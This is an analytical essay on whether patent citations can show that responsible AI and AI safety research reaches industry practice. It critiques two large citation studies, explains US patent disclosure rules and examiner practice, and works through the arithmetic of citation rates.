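# Patent citations as a measure of whether AI safety research is used in practice

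## What a patent citation is and what it would mean for research to reach practice

A patent citation is a reference in a patent to an earlier patent or publication. Many patents cite academic papers, and since about 1980 researchers have counted those citations to study how science contributes to technology. Francis Narin and his colleagues made early counts, reviewed in *Linking Science and Industry* (2025), to measure how heavily a field of technology relied on science. Later researchers start from a set of papers and look for patents that cite them, as a sign that industry has taken up the work. *Impact of Software Engineering Research in Practice* (2022), for instance, traced 1,690 papers from four software engineering venues into the references of 4,354 patents. Bryan, Ozcan and Sampat note in *In-Text Patent Citations* (2019) that US funders such as the National Institutes of Health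 use similar counts to judge what their grants achieved.

Two large studies have applied patent citation analysis to research on responsible AI. The method is attractive partly because patents are public, dated and easy to count. Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024) point out in *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* that responsible AI research also spreads through blogs and news articles, but that nobody has structured data on those channels. Whether patent citations show what AI developers do with safety research depends on what a patent is, why patents cite other work, and what "use" means.

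### What a patent contains

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using, selling or importing an invention, but according to the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), it does not give the owner the right to make the invention. An owner can also hold a patent on something it never builds. An ordinary US patent lasts up to 20 years from the filing date. To get one, the applicant (the person or firm seeking the patent, usually through a patent attorney) needs an invention that works, is new, and is not an obvious change to something already known. The application must also describe the invention clearly enough for others to reproduce it.

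For example, IBM's patent *Unintended Bias Detection in Conversational Agent Platforms with Machine Learning Model* (Rao, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to check whether a chatbot treats people differently because of their sex, race, religion or job. The system takes a sentence from the chatbot's logs, such as "My daughter works as a bartender and needs a credit card", and swaps "daughter" for "son". If the swap changes how the chatbot classifies the customer's request and shifts its confidence by more than a set threshold, the system triggers a change to the underlying model.

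IBM filed the application on January 15, 2020. The patent office published it after the usual 18 months and granted the patent on March 8, 2022. Before the grant, the examiner responsible for deciding whether to grant the patent compared the invention with the prior art, which is everything already public before the application. The USPTO's *Patents Toolkit* lists articles and books as prior art, along with earlier patents.

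The front page of the finished document has the names, the dates, a summary and an official list of references. Next come the drawings, and then the specification, which describes the invention and ends with the claims. The description is meant to teach a competent reader how to make and use the invention. The claims are numbered sentences that define exactly what the owner may stop others from doing. IBM's patent has 20 claims.

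Citations come out of this legal procedure. An examiner can judge novelty only against a record of what came before, so US law requires applicants to disclose any earlier work they know of that bears on whether the invention deserves a patent, and the examiner searches for more. Applicants have no general duty to credit ideas or place their invention among others, as academic authors do when they cite papers. Bryan and colleagues note that inventors may rely on tools that helped build the invention, basic facts that focused the effort, or findings that steered them away from a dead end without having to disclose them.

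### Citations to papers, on the front page and in the text

Most references in patents are to other patents. The rest are called non-patent references, and in US patents they include books, papers and online resources (*Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research*, 2018). IBM's list has 28 earlier patents and published applications and eleven other publications, including a blog post. Non-patent references matter more for tracing academic work, because most academics publish their results and never patent them.

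One of the eleven is *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2017), by Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, academic researchers in Montreal. They surveyed how chatbots that learn from large collections of conversation can go wrong, and ran small experiments on several of these problems. They measured hate speech and offensive language in four common training datasets. Their detector marked 4.5% of entries as offensive in a dataset drawn from political discussions on Reddit.

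Henderson's paper counts as a front-page citation because it is in the patent's official list of references, even though the list continues onto page 2 and the paper appears there. An in-text citation is a reference in the body of the patent, where the applicant explains the background of the invention or how to carry it out. IBM's description cites no papers. Bryan and colleagues give the example of a drug patent whose description refers to a published technique for giving mice cancer, so that the applicant doesn't have to explain the technique.

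The distinction matters because a study that counts only one kind of citation misses most of the other. Bryan and colleagues extracted 2.8 million citations to articles in 244 journals and found that only 24% of front-page citations also appeared in the text of the same patent, while 31% of in-text citations also appeared on the front page. In *Beyond the front page*, Verluise, Cristelli and colleagues (2025) found even less overlap in patents' citations to other patents, and they argue that in-text citations are more likely to come from the inventors.

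### Responsible AI research and AI safety research

The existing counts cover responsible AI research, meaning work on fairness, privacy, explainability, accountability and related effects of AI. AI safety research is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what its makers intend), robustness (keeping it reliable when inputs are unusual or hostile), interpretability (finding out what goes on inside it) and evaluation of dangerous abilities.

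AI safety and responsible AI overlap a good deal in subject matter but much less in who works on them. Henderson and colleagues wrote about bias and privacy, which belong to responsible AI, and in the same few pages about hostile inputs and the safety of systems that learn by trial and error, which are standard safety topics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped collaborations on 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that more than 80% were within either the safety community or the ethics community.

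A study's definition of the field determines which safety papers it includes. Septiandri and colleagues selected papers by their similarity to keywords from a risk framework by the US standards agency NIST. They removed "robustness" because AI papers of every sort use the word, which was a sensible way to avoid false matches but left a central safety topic without its own keyword. Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, define the field more broadly, as the study of AI's ethical and societal implications. Their examples of responsible AI research include Anthropic's interpretability work and Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic for training a model on written principles. But they trained their main classifier to recognize the field from papers at three conferences devoted to fairness, ethics and social effects,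 so it may well have classified safety papers that use different vocabulary as "conventional AI".

A low patent citation count for responsible AI papers is decent evidence about fairness and privacy research, but weaker evidence about alignment research or testing for dangerous abilities. There is plenty of safety research to count. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, lists 11,829 English-language AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a US organization. Microsoft had an author on 326 articles worldwide and IBM on 241.

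### Five meanings of "reaching practice"

People who ask whether research reaches practice may mean different things. At a minimum, they may mean that developers know of a result, for example, that somebody at IBM has heard of Henderson's paper. They may mean that developers build further research on it, for instance by turning its warnings about bias into a new detection method. More strictly, they may mean that a team uses the result in training or testing a system, which would require IBM's engineers to run swapped sentences through a real chatbot and retrain it where the answers diverge. More strictly still, they may mean that the check ships in a product, as a standing feature of the chatbot software that IBM sells. Most people ultimately care whether harm goes down, so that a bank's customer gets the same answer about a credit card whether she mentions a son or a daughter.

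Uptake here means using a research result to build, test, release or run an AI system, so it includes use in training as well as in a shipped product. Knowing about a paper does not count as uptake, and neither does further research on it until someone applies the outcome to a system.

Developers can reach a later one of these stages without going through the earlier ones. For example, an engineer can run a fairness metric from AI Fairness 360, IBM's free toolkit of more than 70 such metrics, every week without ever learning who proposed it. Ahmed and colleagues mention the toolkit as a way for research to enter products without passing through a patent.

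Research can also be used without reducing harm. Henderson and colleagues tested a published technique for removing gender bias from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. They gave two models, one with the treated embeddings and one without, the names of 100 gender-stereotyped professions as prompts. With the treated embeddings, the male share of the gendered words that followed "the evangelist" fell from 83% to 71%, but the average shift toward balance across the professions was only about 1 to 2.5%. A company that adopted the technique could fairly claim to use responsible AI research even though it had reduced gender bias only slightly.

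By comparison, IBM's citation shows only that someone acting for IBM knew of Henderson's paper before the patent was complete. IBM's inventors may also have drawn on the paper, since the patent's description lists paraphrases and incorrect spellings among the ways to alter a sentence, and Henderson's team had used both to throw chatbots off. But the inventors could have found both ideas elsewhere, and they credit nobody for them. The patent also contains no evidence that IBM ran the method on a chatbot with real customers. Its figures, such as the 17.3% of 400,000 logged utterances that mention a protected trait, are illustrations.

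### The argument behind the measure

Ahmed and colleagues argue that firms which incorporate responsible AI research into their products will probably cite it in their patents. They give IBM's chatbot patent, which cites Henderson's paper, as an example of research influencing a firm's innovations. The argument depends on five premises.

1. When developers use a research result, that use leads to inventions which they patent.
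2. Those patents cite the paper that reported the result.
3. A citation to a paper reflects use of that paper in making the invention.
4. The databases behind the count record the citation and match it to the right paper.
5. Enough time has passed for the patent to appear before the count ends.

Some of these premises hold more clearly than others in the chatbot case. IBM sought a patent, and the patent cites the paper. The databases are good, if imperfect. Ahmed's team used Marx and Fuegi's dataset, *Reliance on Science in Patenting*, which covers both front-page and in-text citations. *Reliance on Science by Inventors* reports that the pair's software can find 87.6% of in-text citations to papers at an accuracy of 99.4%. Henderson's team released the paper in November 2017 and IBM's patent issued in March 2022, so a count of granted patents that stopped at the end of 2021 would have missed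 the citation. The patent itself cannot settle whether the citation reflects use. *Linking Science and Industry* repeats a warning from the older literature against treating such citations as clear signs that knowledge moved directly from a paper into a technology.

People draw two inferences from patent counts. The first is that if a patent cites a paper, somebody used the paper. This depends on citations reflecting use and on the database having matched the reference to the right paper. It doesn't depend on how many other users never filed a patent. The second inference is that if no patent cites a paper, nobody used it. For that to hold, use has to lead to patents, the patents have to cite the paper, the database has to catch the citation, and enough time has to have passed. If any of these conditions fails, research can be in daily use and have no recorded patent citations.

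A little arithmetic shows that either inference can fail while the other holds. Let *u* be the share of papers that developers use, *s* the chance that a patent cites a paper in use, and *f* the chance that a patent cites a paper nobody used. The share of papers with a citation is then

*c* = *us* + (1 − *u*)*f*.

The probability that a paper with a citation is in use is *us*/*c*, and the probability that a paper without one is not in use is (1 − *u*)(1 − *f*)/(1 − *c*). Suppose developers use 200 of 1,000 papers. If patents cite ten of the 200 and none of the rest (*s* = 0.05, *f* = 0), every cited paper is in use, but so are 190 of the 990 uncited papers. If patents instead cite all 200, along with 300 unused papers that attorneys listed as a precaution and no inventor read (*s* = 1, *f* = 0.375), none of the uncited papers is in use, but only 200 of the 500 cited papers are.

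Patents had cited 10.1% of the 3.4 million articles that Bryan and colleagues examined across medicine, engineering, computer science and other fields. Few people would conclude that the rest were useless to industry. The studies of responsible AI therefore rely less on the number of citations than on a comparison with other AI research. If *f* is close to zero, the ratio between two fields' citation rates is *u*₁*s*₁/(*u*₂*s*₂), which matches the ratio of use only if *s*₁ and *s*₂ are equal. A tenfold gap could mean that developers use one field's papers ten times as often, or that they use both at the same rate but are ten times as likely to patent, and cite, what they make from one of them. Ahmed and colleagues accept that some responsible AI research does not lend itself to patents at all, so the two values of *s* can't be assumed to be equal.

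## What counts of patent citations to responsible AI papers have found

Both large studies of responsible AI research found that US patents seldom cite it. Ahmed and colleagues (2024, revised January 2026) looked for citations to everything 1,771 companies and 100 universities published over thirteen years. Septiandri and colleagues did the same for a much smaller set of 1,747 papers.

Ahmed found that patents cited 88 responsible AI papers with an industry author, compared with 7,532 papers on conventional AI. But companies also published far fewer responsible AI papers, and adjusting for that shrinks the gap to roughly twofold and may eliminate it.

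### How Ahmed and colleagues made their count

Ahmed's team selected every company with at least one US patent in the patent office's main class for AI methods. From the Scopus database, they downloaded all the peer-reviewed papers those companies published between 2010 and 2022, on any subject, for a total of 679,919. The same search for 100 US universities with a large output in computer science gave 5,265,419 papers.

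Next they had to sort the papers into responsible AI, conventional AI and everything else. They trained two classifiers on 7,355 papers, 930 of which they had labeled as responsible AI. One classifier, a language model called SciBERT, scores the abstract. The other, called XGBoost, scores the title together with the name of the journal or conference. A paper counts as responsible AI if

0.7 × (abstract score) + 0.3 × (title and venue score) > 0.5.

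The team added papers from the three responsible AI conferences, and papers whose title or abstract contained at least one of more than 170 keywords that eight experts had helped choose. For industry, 160 papers came from the conferences and 3,311 from the keyword search. For universities, the numbers were 802 and 30,326.

The team found the patents by looking up each paper's DOI, a permanent code that identifies a publication, in Marx and Fuegi's dataset of 32.7 million citations from US patents to papers. Matching by DOI avoids confusion between papers with similar titles, but it misses any paper without a DOI. The team counted each paper once, however many patents cited it.

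| | Papers with an industry author | Papers with a university author |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the search | 683,390 | 5,296,547 |
| Papers that any US patent cited | 34,590 | 156,140 |
| – responsible AI | 88 | 396 |
| – conventional AI | 7,532 | 15,236 |
| – not about AI | 26,970 | 140,508 |
| Responsible AI papers that AI patents cited (to 2018) | 3 | 17 |
| Conventional AI papers that AI patents cited (to 2018) | 1,438 | 1,949 |

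The last two rows come from a second search, which used a separate list of 141,770 AI patents from 1985 to 2018. The responsible AI figures in both searches are based on few patents. In the full set, 246 patents cited the 88 industry papers and 983 cited the 396 university papers. In the AI set, five patents cited the three industry papers and 22 cited the 17 university papers.

Ahmed and colleagues describe all of these as industry patents. However, they don't mention removing university-owned patents, so some of the citations to academic work may come from patents on academics' own inventions.

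They read the result as a sign of "limited integration of this research stream into commercial development". They also noticed that IBM, Microsoft and Google own the most citing patents and publish a lot of responsible AI research. They connect this to the theory of absorptive capacity, which is that a firm has to do research in a field before it can make good use of what outsiders discover there. This is plausible, but all three are very large companies, and a firm with more patents has more chances to cite anything. The study doesn't give the share of each firm's patents that cite responsible AI research, which would help to separate the two explanations.

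### How often patents cite the average paper

Patents cited about 86 industry papers on conventional AI for every industry paper on responsible AI. For university papers, the ratio was 38 to 1. These ratios depend on both how many papers each field produced and how likely a patent was to cite any one of them. If industry had published 86 conventional AI papers for every responsible AI paper, and patents were equally likely to cite a paper of either kind, the ratio would still be about 86 to 1.

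The study's totals allow a rough correction. Patents cited 34,590 of the 683,390 industry papers, or 5.1%. Ahmed and colleagues do not say how many of these papers were on responsible AI, but the keyword search alone found 3,311. If all of those count as responsible AI, patents cited at most 2.7% of industry's responsible AI papers (88 out of 3,311). The average industry paper was therefore at least 1.9 times as likely to be cited in a patent as an industry paper on responsible AI. For universities, patents cited 2.9% of all papers and at most 1.3% of responsible AI papers (396 out of 30,326), so the ratio was at least 2.3.

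These gaps are minimums, because any responsible AI papers that the keyword search missed would lower the responsible AI rate. The conferences supplied 160 industry papers, and the classifier identified 391 responsible AI papers whose authors all worked in industry. Adding both brings the total to as many as 3,862 and lowers the rate to 2.3%. Papers that companies wrote jointly with universities would lower it again, but the study doesn't report how many there were.

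The calculation also depends on whether the keyword papers count as responsible AI, which the study leaves unclear. It describes sorting the cited papers with the classifier, but a footnote mentions a slight overcount of responsible AI papers because of the keyword sample, which suggests that keyword papers went directly into the total.

If they did not, patents cited up to 3.8% of responsible AI papers, which is more than the 2.9% for university papers in general. The 3.8% is based on the 10,408 responsible AI papers the classifier found whose authors all worked at the 100 universities. The responsible AI rate would fall below the general rate only if joint papers with industry, and any others the classifier accepted, brought the total above about 13,400. For industry papers, the corresponding threshold is about 1,740.

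A further problem is that the 5.1% and 2.9% rates cover papers on every subject, including medicine and materials science, whereas the comparison people care about is with conventional AI. For that, one would need to know how many conventional AI papers the firms and universities published, and the study doesn't say. The ratio between the two citation rates is

(responsible AI papers cited ÷ conventional AI papers cited) ÷ (responsible AI papers published ÷ conventional AI papers published).

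Patents cited 2.6 responsible AI papers from universities for every 100 conventional ones, and 1.2 from industry. The same ratio among published papers can only be guessed, but Ahmed and colleagues give a hint by drawing a reference line at 2.5 per 100 in their charts of research output.

If universities published responsible AI papers at exactly the rate on the reference line, patents would cite their responsible AI papers about as often as their conventional ones. For firms publishing at that rate, patents would cite responsible AI papers about half as often as conventional ones. Leading firms publish proportionally less responsible AI than leading universities do, which would make the gap for industry even smaller. The reference line is based on papers that the classifier picked out, so the results would differ if many of the cited papers came from the keyword search.

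The raw counts still show that very little of the science behind corporate patents is responsible AI research. But they are only weak evidence that companies pass over responsible AI papers when they look for useful research, which is what people who read "88 against 7,532" are likely to conclude. A proper test would need the number of responsible and conventional AI papers published each year, with duplicates removed, and the number of each that patents cited.

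### Which firms, papers and patents the count included

Ahmed's list of firms includes only companies that held an AI patent. This makes the low count somewhat more surprising, since firms that patent AI are the most likely to produce patent citations. It also makes the study a poor guide to companies that develop AI without patenting much. Papers by employees of those companies could enter the count only through the conference and keyword searches, which supplied about 0.5% of the industry papers.

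The 100 firms with the most AI papers include Ford, Chevron, Pfizer and a Detroit hospital group, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. DeepMind is 37th. The list is a fair sample of large companies that use AI somewhere in their business, and most of them have never trained a leading general-purpose model.

The restriction to peer-reviewed papers matters even more for safety research. Ahmed and colleagues cite Constitutional AI as a preprint and Anthropic's interpretability work as a technical report on the company's website, so neither version would have qualified for their count. The interpretability report also came out in 2024, two years after the count ended.

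They acknowledge that firms do research which they never publish or never submit for peer review. They respond that peer review and contact with academics help firms absorb outside research and earn public trust. That may be a good reason for companies to publish in journals, but the research they don't publish there is still missing from the data.

The classifier is another source of error. The team checked 500 of its decisions by hand and found 38 mistakes, an accuracy of 92.4%. They do not report how many of the mistakes involved responsible AI, which matters most for such a small category. If just 1% of the 7,532 cited conventional AI papers were really about responsible AI, the industry count would rise from 88 to 163.

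The classifier may have missed technical safety papers because of their venue as well as their vocabulary. It takes the venue's name into account, and all the training papers from the three big machine learning conferences (222 from NeurIPS, 188 from ICML and 193 from ICLR) were used as examples of papers on other topics. The team had checked that these papers were not about responsible AI, so the labels may be right, but the classifier had no examples of responsible AI papers from those conferences to learn from.

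A paper with a title and venue score of zero needs an abstract score above 0.71 to qualify, while a paper with a perfect title and venue score needs only 0.29. A paper on alignment at NeurIPS would therefore need a higher abstract score than the same paper at an ethics conference.

The keywords, by contrast, match too many papers. They include "AI safety", "value alignment" and "robust AI", but also "climate change", "intellectual property", "harmony" and "toxicity", a common word in research on new drugs. Ahmed and colleagues warn that keyword searches exaggerate the amount of responsible AI research, and give the example of a paper about "proportional fairness" in Wi-Fi networks. To test their classifier, they sorted the papers again, first with keywords alone and then with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. With both methods, they still found that firms publish proportionally less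 responsible AI research than universities. But they did not repeat the patent count with either method, so it is unknown how much the 88 and the 396 would change.

The search of AI patents, which produced the study's most extreme ratios (3 papers against 1,438 and 17 against 1,949), has a more basic weakness. Its patents stop in 2018, the year the specialist conferences that Ahmed's team used to define responsible AI first appear in their data. A US patent typically takes 24 to 30 months from filing to grant, so inventors wrote most of the patents granted by the end of 2018 before those conferences had published anything. Conventional AI papers from 2010 onward, however, had up to eight years to attract citations.

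Safety research was also young. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) found in *AI safety* that activity in the field had grown significantly only since 2015.

Ahmed and colleagues accept that their count may be too low because research takes time to reach products. They reply that firms can pick up new academic work quickly, since some AI patents cite recent papers on conventional AI. This reply would be convincing if they had compared papers of the same age. Without a breakdown by year, the AI patent figures mostly reflect how little responsible AI research there was to cite before 2018. The main search runs to 2022, so this problem affects it less, but it also compares an old field with a new one.

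Some responsible AI research cannot be patented, so the paper also mentions ethics offices and certification as ways for firms to put it into practice. Its summary of the patent results offers three possible explanations without choosing among them: firms may have other research priorities, the findings may not suit patentable inventions, or firms may lack the expertise to apply them. The summary is more cautious than the abstract, which says that industry patents "infrequently draw upon insights from the responsible AI literature".

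### The 1,747 papers of Septiandri and colleagues

Septiandri and colleagues, three researchers at Nokia Bell Labs, avoided the problem of the missing denominator by first choosing a set of papers and then counting those that patents had cited. They collected papers from highly ranked venues in six areas of computer science and all papers from FAccT and AIES, the two main responsible AI conferences. They added 57,754 papers from Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to public software. Limiting the set to 2015–2022 and removing surveys, tutorials and benchmarks left 174,705 papers.

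To identify responsible AI papers, they used a language model to turn each abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They did the same for 25 keywords, such as "fairness" and "carbon footprint", and measured how close each abstract came to its nearest keyword. They kept the closest 1%, or 1,747 of 174,705 papers, so the sample size doesn't indicate how large the field is. They chose a strict cut-off because they preferred missing some relevant papers to including irrelevant ones.

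They found the patent citations by matching titles and authors' names, not DOIs, across 15 million US patents. They used the patents' reference lists, so they would have missed papers that appear only in the body of a patent. They also searched for public code repositories on GitHub.

| Topic | Papers | Cited in a patent | With a code repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 557 | 27 (4.8%) | 264 (47.4%) |
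| Privacy | 538 | 40 (7.4%) | 283 (52.6%) |
| Accountability | 318 | 9 (2.8%) | 132 (41.5%) |
| Explainability | 219 | 12 (5.5%) | 121 (55.3%) |
| Sustainability | 115 | 9 (7.8%) | 60 (52.2%) |
| All | 1,747 | 97 (5.6%) | 860 (49.2%) |

Patents had cited 97 of the papers, or 5.6%. This is at least twice the rate that Ahmed's keyword sample implies for industry papers and four times the rate for university papers. A higher rate is to be expected because Ahmed's keyword sample included papers from obscure journals as well as famous conferences, while Septiandri's team mostly used leading venues and dropped any paper with fewer academic citations than years since publication. Papers that academics cite heavily also tend to be the ones that patents cite. The 97 papers averaged 329 academic citations each, compared with 33 for the other 1,650.

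Most differences between topics are too small to interpret. Sustainability has the highest rate, but patents cited only nine of its papers, and its 95% confidence interval, about 4% to 14%, includes the rates for fairness, privacy and explainability. The study's table gives the sustainability rate as 7.8% of 115 papers, but its text gives 7.2% of 111.

One of the nine, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, is a well-known paper about the cost of maintaining machine learning software and has little to do with energy or the environment. The difference between privacy (7.4%) and accountability (2.8%) is less likely to be due to chance. It also makes sense, because privacy papers often contain algorithms that an inventor could build on, while many accountability papers are about audits and governance.

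Septiandri and colleagues found that Cornell University had the most patent-cited papers, with five, followed by Google with four. Of the 20 institutions with the most papers cited in patents or repositories, five were in Europe and five in Asia. All 100 universities in Ahmed's study are American, so its university count includes foreign research only if it had an American co-author, appeared at one of the three conferences or matched a keyword.

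The repository figures are much higher than the patent figures, with code for 49% of the papers. This is partly because of how the team built the sample. They added papers from Papers With Code because those papers had public code, and these could make up as much as a third of the 174,705 papers from which the team selected. The 49% is therefore probably higher than the share for responsible AI papers in general.

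A repository is also weak evidence that anyone besides the authors has used the research. The typical paper with code had just one repository, which may well contain the authors' own software. Patents had cited 7.3% of the papers with a repository and 3.8% of those without one, so the two measures overlap a little more than chance would predict.

### The comparison with computer vision and language processing

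A rate of 5.6% is hard to judge without a comparison, so Septiandri and colleagues ran the same analysis on two other areas of AI. They report that about 16.9% of computer vision papers and 18.7% of natural language processing papers "went into patents or code repositories", and they explain why the rates for responsible AI are lower.

As written, the comparison contradicts the study's table. The study reports that 63 responsible AI papers had both a patent citation and a repository, so 97 + 860 − 63 = 894 papers, or 51%, had at least one of the two. Going by the study's wording, responsible AI papers were therefore about three times as likely as papers in the other two fields to have a patent citation or a repository.

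The comparison may be meant to cover patents alone. In that case, the paper's explanation of "lower rates" would make sense, and papers in the other fields would be about three times as likely as responsible AI papers to have a patent citation. This reading seems more natural, but the published figures are not enough to confirm it. Comparing the 16.9% and 18.7% with the 5.6% therefore assumes that all three measure the same thing.

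Even if the threefold gap is real, it would need some adjustment for the age of the papers. Responsible AI papers became more common from 2017 onward, so many had only a few years to be cited in a patent before the data ended in 2022. Septiandri and colleagues estimate that responsible AI papers take more than eight years on average to be cited in a patent, and they say the field's youth is one possible reason for its lower rate.

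They also suggest that the rate is low because researchers do too little to turn their results into practical inventions. They recommend mentors from industry, "patent clinics" where researchers can meet patent experts, and research priorities closer to what companies want. These recommendations make sense only if the low rate means that the research is not being used in practice. But they say they could not determine why a patent cites a paper. They tried to sort citations by purpose and gave up because the results were too unreliable. They also say that they looked only at US patents and GitHub, and that their measures do not capture wider effects on society.

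### Counts limited to AI safety

Neither study reports a separate figure for AI safety. Ahmed's team searched for safety keywords but combined those results with the rest. Septiandri and colleagues were less likely to find safety papers. Besides "robustness", they removed "safety", "security", "reliability" and "controllability" from their keywords, and none of their five topics corresponds to alignment or to keeping a system under human control. They also left out benchmarks, which would have excluded many tests for dangerous abilities, because researchers often publish such tests as benchmarks.

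Studies that do single out safety research suggest that the results depend heavily on which companies are included. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by leading US universities and a small group of companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Safety and reliability was the subject of 255 of the 1,272 company papers (20%) and 438 of the 3,140 university papers (14%).

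Ahmed's team found the opposite for responsible AI, where firms devoted a smaller share of their research to the subject than universities did. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and companies and use different definitions. But a finding about 1,771 patent holders may not apply to the few firms that build the most advanced models.

ETO's Research Almanac, an online tool with a page for each research topic, is the most promising source for a safety-only patent count. According to ETO's *Documentation*, people can use the Almanac to explore the impact of research on patents. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* directs readers to a "Patents and industry" section on the AI safety page.

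Patent figures for AI safety could at least be compared with a known total, since ETO counted about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. But they would provide little information about alignment in particular, because ETO used a deliberately broad definition that includes security and related concerns, and trained a classifier to find "everything in the ballpark".

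## Who adds the citations to a patent, and why

Applicants supply about 95% of the front-page citations to papers in US patents. "Applicant" covers lawyers as well as inventors, and lawyers have good reasons to list papers that the inventors never used. A common objection to patent counts, that patent examiners add most of the citations, applies only to citations to earlier patents, where it was true of the average US patent in the early 2000s.

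### From the first disclosure to the front page

Every US patent application starts with a duty to disclose prior art, which falls on people rather than companies. The USPTO's *Duty of Disclosure, Candor, and Good Faith* lists the inventors, the attorneys or agents who handle the application, and anyone else who is substantively involved in preparing it. For IBM's chatbot patent, that would mean the engineers who devised the bias check and the lawyers who wrote the application.

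Applicants must disclose whatever they know that is "material", meaning that it would count against one of their claims or contradict something they have argued. A paper that had already proposed swapping "daughter" for "son" to expose a biased chatbot would be material to IBM's application. But applicants may leave out a reference that only repeats what the examiner already has. If two papers had proposed the swap, IBM could list the later one and omit the original.

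The duty covers only what these people know. Lemley and Sampat (2012) explain in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* that applicants do not have to search for prior art. Alcácer and Gittelman (2004) suggest in *How do I know what you know?* that engineers may therefore have a reason to avoid learning about related inventions.

The attorney files the references in a form called an information disclosure statement. If anyone with the duty to disclose hides a material reference in bad faith, every claim in the patent becomes invalid, including claims that the reference does not affect. Alcácer and Gittelman quote an attorney and former IBM engineer who told a USPTO hearing in 1999 that IBM's lawyers used to warn engineers that failing to disclose relevant publications could mean prison for fraud and the end of the responsible lawyer's career.

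Listing an unnecessary reference carries no comparable risk, and the USPTO advises applicants to consider submitting a reference when in doubt. An attorney told Marx and Fuegi, when they were compiling *Reliance on Science in Patenting*, that a long list can also strengthen the patent, because the law presumes a patent valid over the references on its front page. A rival who later challenges the patent should find it harder to use those references against it.

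Some applicants may still prefer to keep damaging references from the examiner. Lampe estimated in 2012 that applicants withhold 21–33% of relevant citations. Kenneth Younge and his co-authors dispute this, arguing that Lampe's method fits neither the legal standards nor the way applicants normally file references (EPFL announcement, *New publication on Strategic Citation by Prof. Kenneth Younge*). If Lampe were right, patent citation counts would miss some of the papers closest to the inventions, since those are the most likely to block a patent.

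References also come from outside the company. A firm that seeks patents abroad receives search reports from foreign patent offices, and the USPTO encourages applicants to check these for anything material. According to a USPTO notice on disclosure statements, applicants can file references from a recent foreign report whether or not anyone with the duty to disclose already knew of them. Competitors can also send publications to the USPTO to try to narrow or block the patent.

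The application then goes to an examiner, who reads the list and searches for more references. Lemley and Sampat cite an estimate that examiners spend an average of 18 hours on an application over three to four years. An examiner needs references to reject a claim as old or obvious, but has little incentive to search for longer than necessary. When Lemley and Sampat wrote, examiners earned credit toward bonuses and promotion for issuing a first decision and for closing a case, but not for searching. Examiners with at least eight years' experience added about 1.7 fewer patents to the list than those with less than two.

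Examiners reject most applications at first. Lemley and Sampat followed 9,960 applications from January 2001 and found that examiners had rejected 82% of the successful ones at least once. The applicant can reply by disputing the rejection or narrowing the claims. IBM, for example, might have limited a claim to checks that change the chatbot's model once its confidence shifts by a set amount. The duty of disclosure continues until the patent issues, so the applicant can keep adding citations during these exchanges.

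A patent's front page lists the references that the examiner considered. Since 2001 it has also shown whether each came from the examiner or the applicant, but these labels are not fully reliable. Examiners told Marx and Fuegi that when they decide to cite something from the applicant's own list, the patent may credit it to the examiner, though they thought this was uncommon.

IBM could have added Henderson's paper to its list at any of these steps. The label on the front page distinguishes the examiner's references from IBM's, but it doesn't show whether IBM's came from its engineers or its lawyers.

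### The examiners' share

*Patent Citations as a Measure of Knowledge Flows* (Alcácer and Gittelman, 2006) was among the first studies to use the new labels. It found that examiners added two-thirds of the citations on the average US patent, and all of the citations on 40% of patents. *Applicant and examiner citations in U.S. patents* (Alcácer, Gittelman and Sampat, 2009) covered all patents granted from 2001 to 2003 and found that examiners added 63% of the citations on the average patent.

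These figures are averages across patents, which can differ from the share of all citations. In their 2004 draft, which covered 442,839 patents and 5.4 million citations, Alcácer and Gittelman reported that examiners added 67% of the citations on the average patent but only 40% of all citations. The two differ because applicants who submit references often submit many. Suppose one patent has five citations, all from the examiner, and another has 45, of which the examiner added 15. The examiners' shares are 100% and 33%, which average 67%, but examiners added only 20 of the 50 citations, or 40%.

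The 40% figure is the better guide to who added a randomly chosen citation. But both of Alcácer and Gittelman's figures cover only citations to patents, not to papers.

Examiners add a much smaller share of the citations to papers than of the citations to patents. Lemley and Sampat counted both kinds in 6,528 patents granted from 2001 applications. Examiners accounted for 43.6% of the citations to patents but only 9.5% of those to other publications. The averages in the same study imply higher shares, 54% and 10%. Examiners added nearly six patents to the average list, and one publication to every six lists.

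Lemley and Sampat's "publications" can include product manuals, websites and other documents that are not research. Marx and Fuegi counted only references that they could match to a scientific article. They found that applicants added 94.9% of these references on the front pages of patents granted from 2006 to 2018, and examiners added 4.9%.

Marx and Fuegi also asked two patent attorneys and two examiners why this is so. Examiners know the patent literature well and prefer to cite patents, because it can be harder to determine exactly what a paper discloses and how it bears on a claim. Attorneys also know the patents, but not the academic literature. Inventors know the academic literature and are the main source of cited papers, but one attorney guessed that "maybe one out of twenty" knows of a relevant patent.

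The examiners' share may be higher than 4.9% for AI papers. That figure covers every field, and the life sciences supply most of the journals that patents cite most often. Alcácer and colleagues found that examiners add a larger share of the citations in computing, electronics and communications patents, and in patents from companies that file many. IBM, Microsoft and Google, which own the most patents that cite responsible AI research, fit both descriptions. Both examiners Marx and Fuegi interviewed said they regularly search Google Scholar or similar tools, where AI papers are easy to find.

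Still, examiners would supply half of the citations to AI papers only if their share were ten times the general rate. At the general rate, examiners would have added the citations in only about 12 of the 246 patents that cite Ahmed's 88 industry papers, assuming one front-page citation per patent. Researchers can count the examiners' share directly instead of relying on the general rate, because *Reliance on Science in Patenting*, the dataset that Ahmed's team used, labels each citation as the applicant's or the examiner's.

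### European patents

The reverse is true in Europe, where Criscuolo and Verspagen found in 2008 that examiners add more than 90% of the citations in applications to the European Patent Office. The main reason is legal. According to the abstract in EPFL's announcement, the United States is the only country that requires applicants to cite the relevant documents they know of. Elsewhere, finding prior art is mostly the examiner's job.

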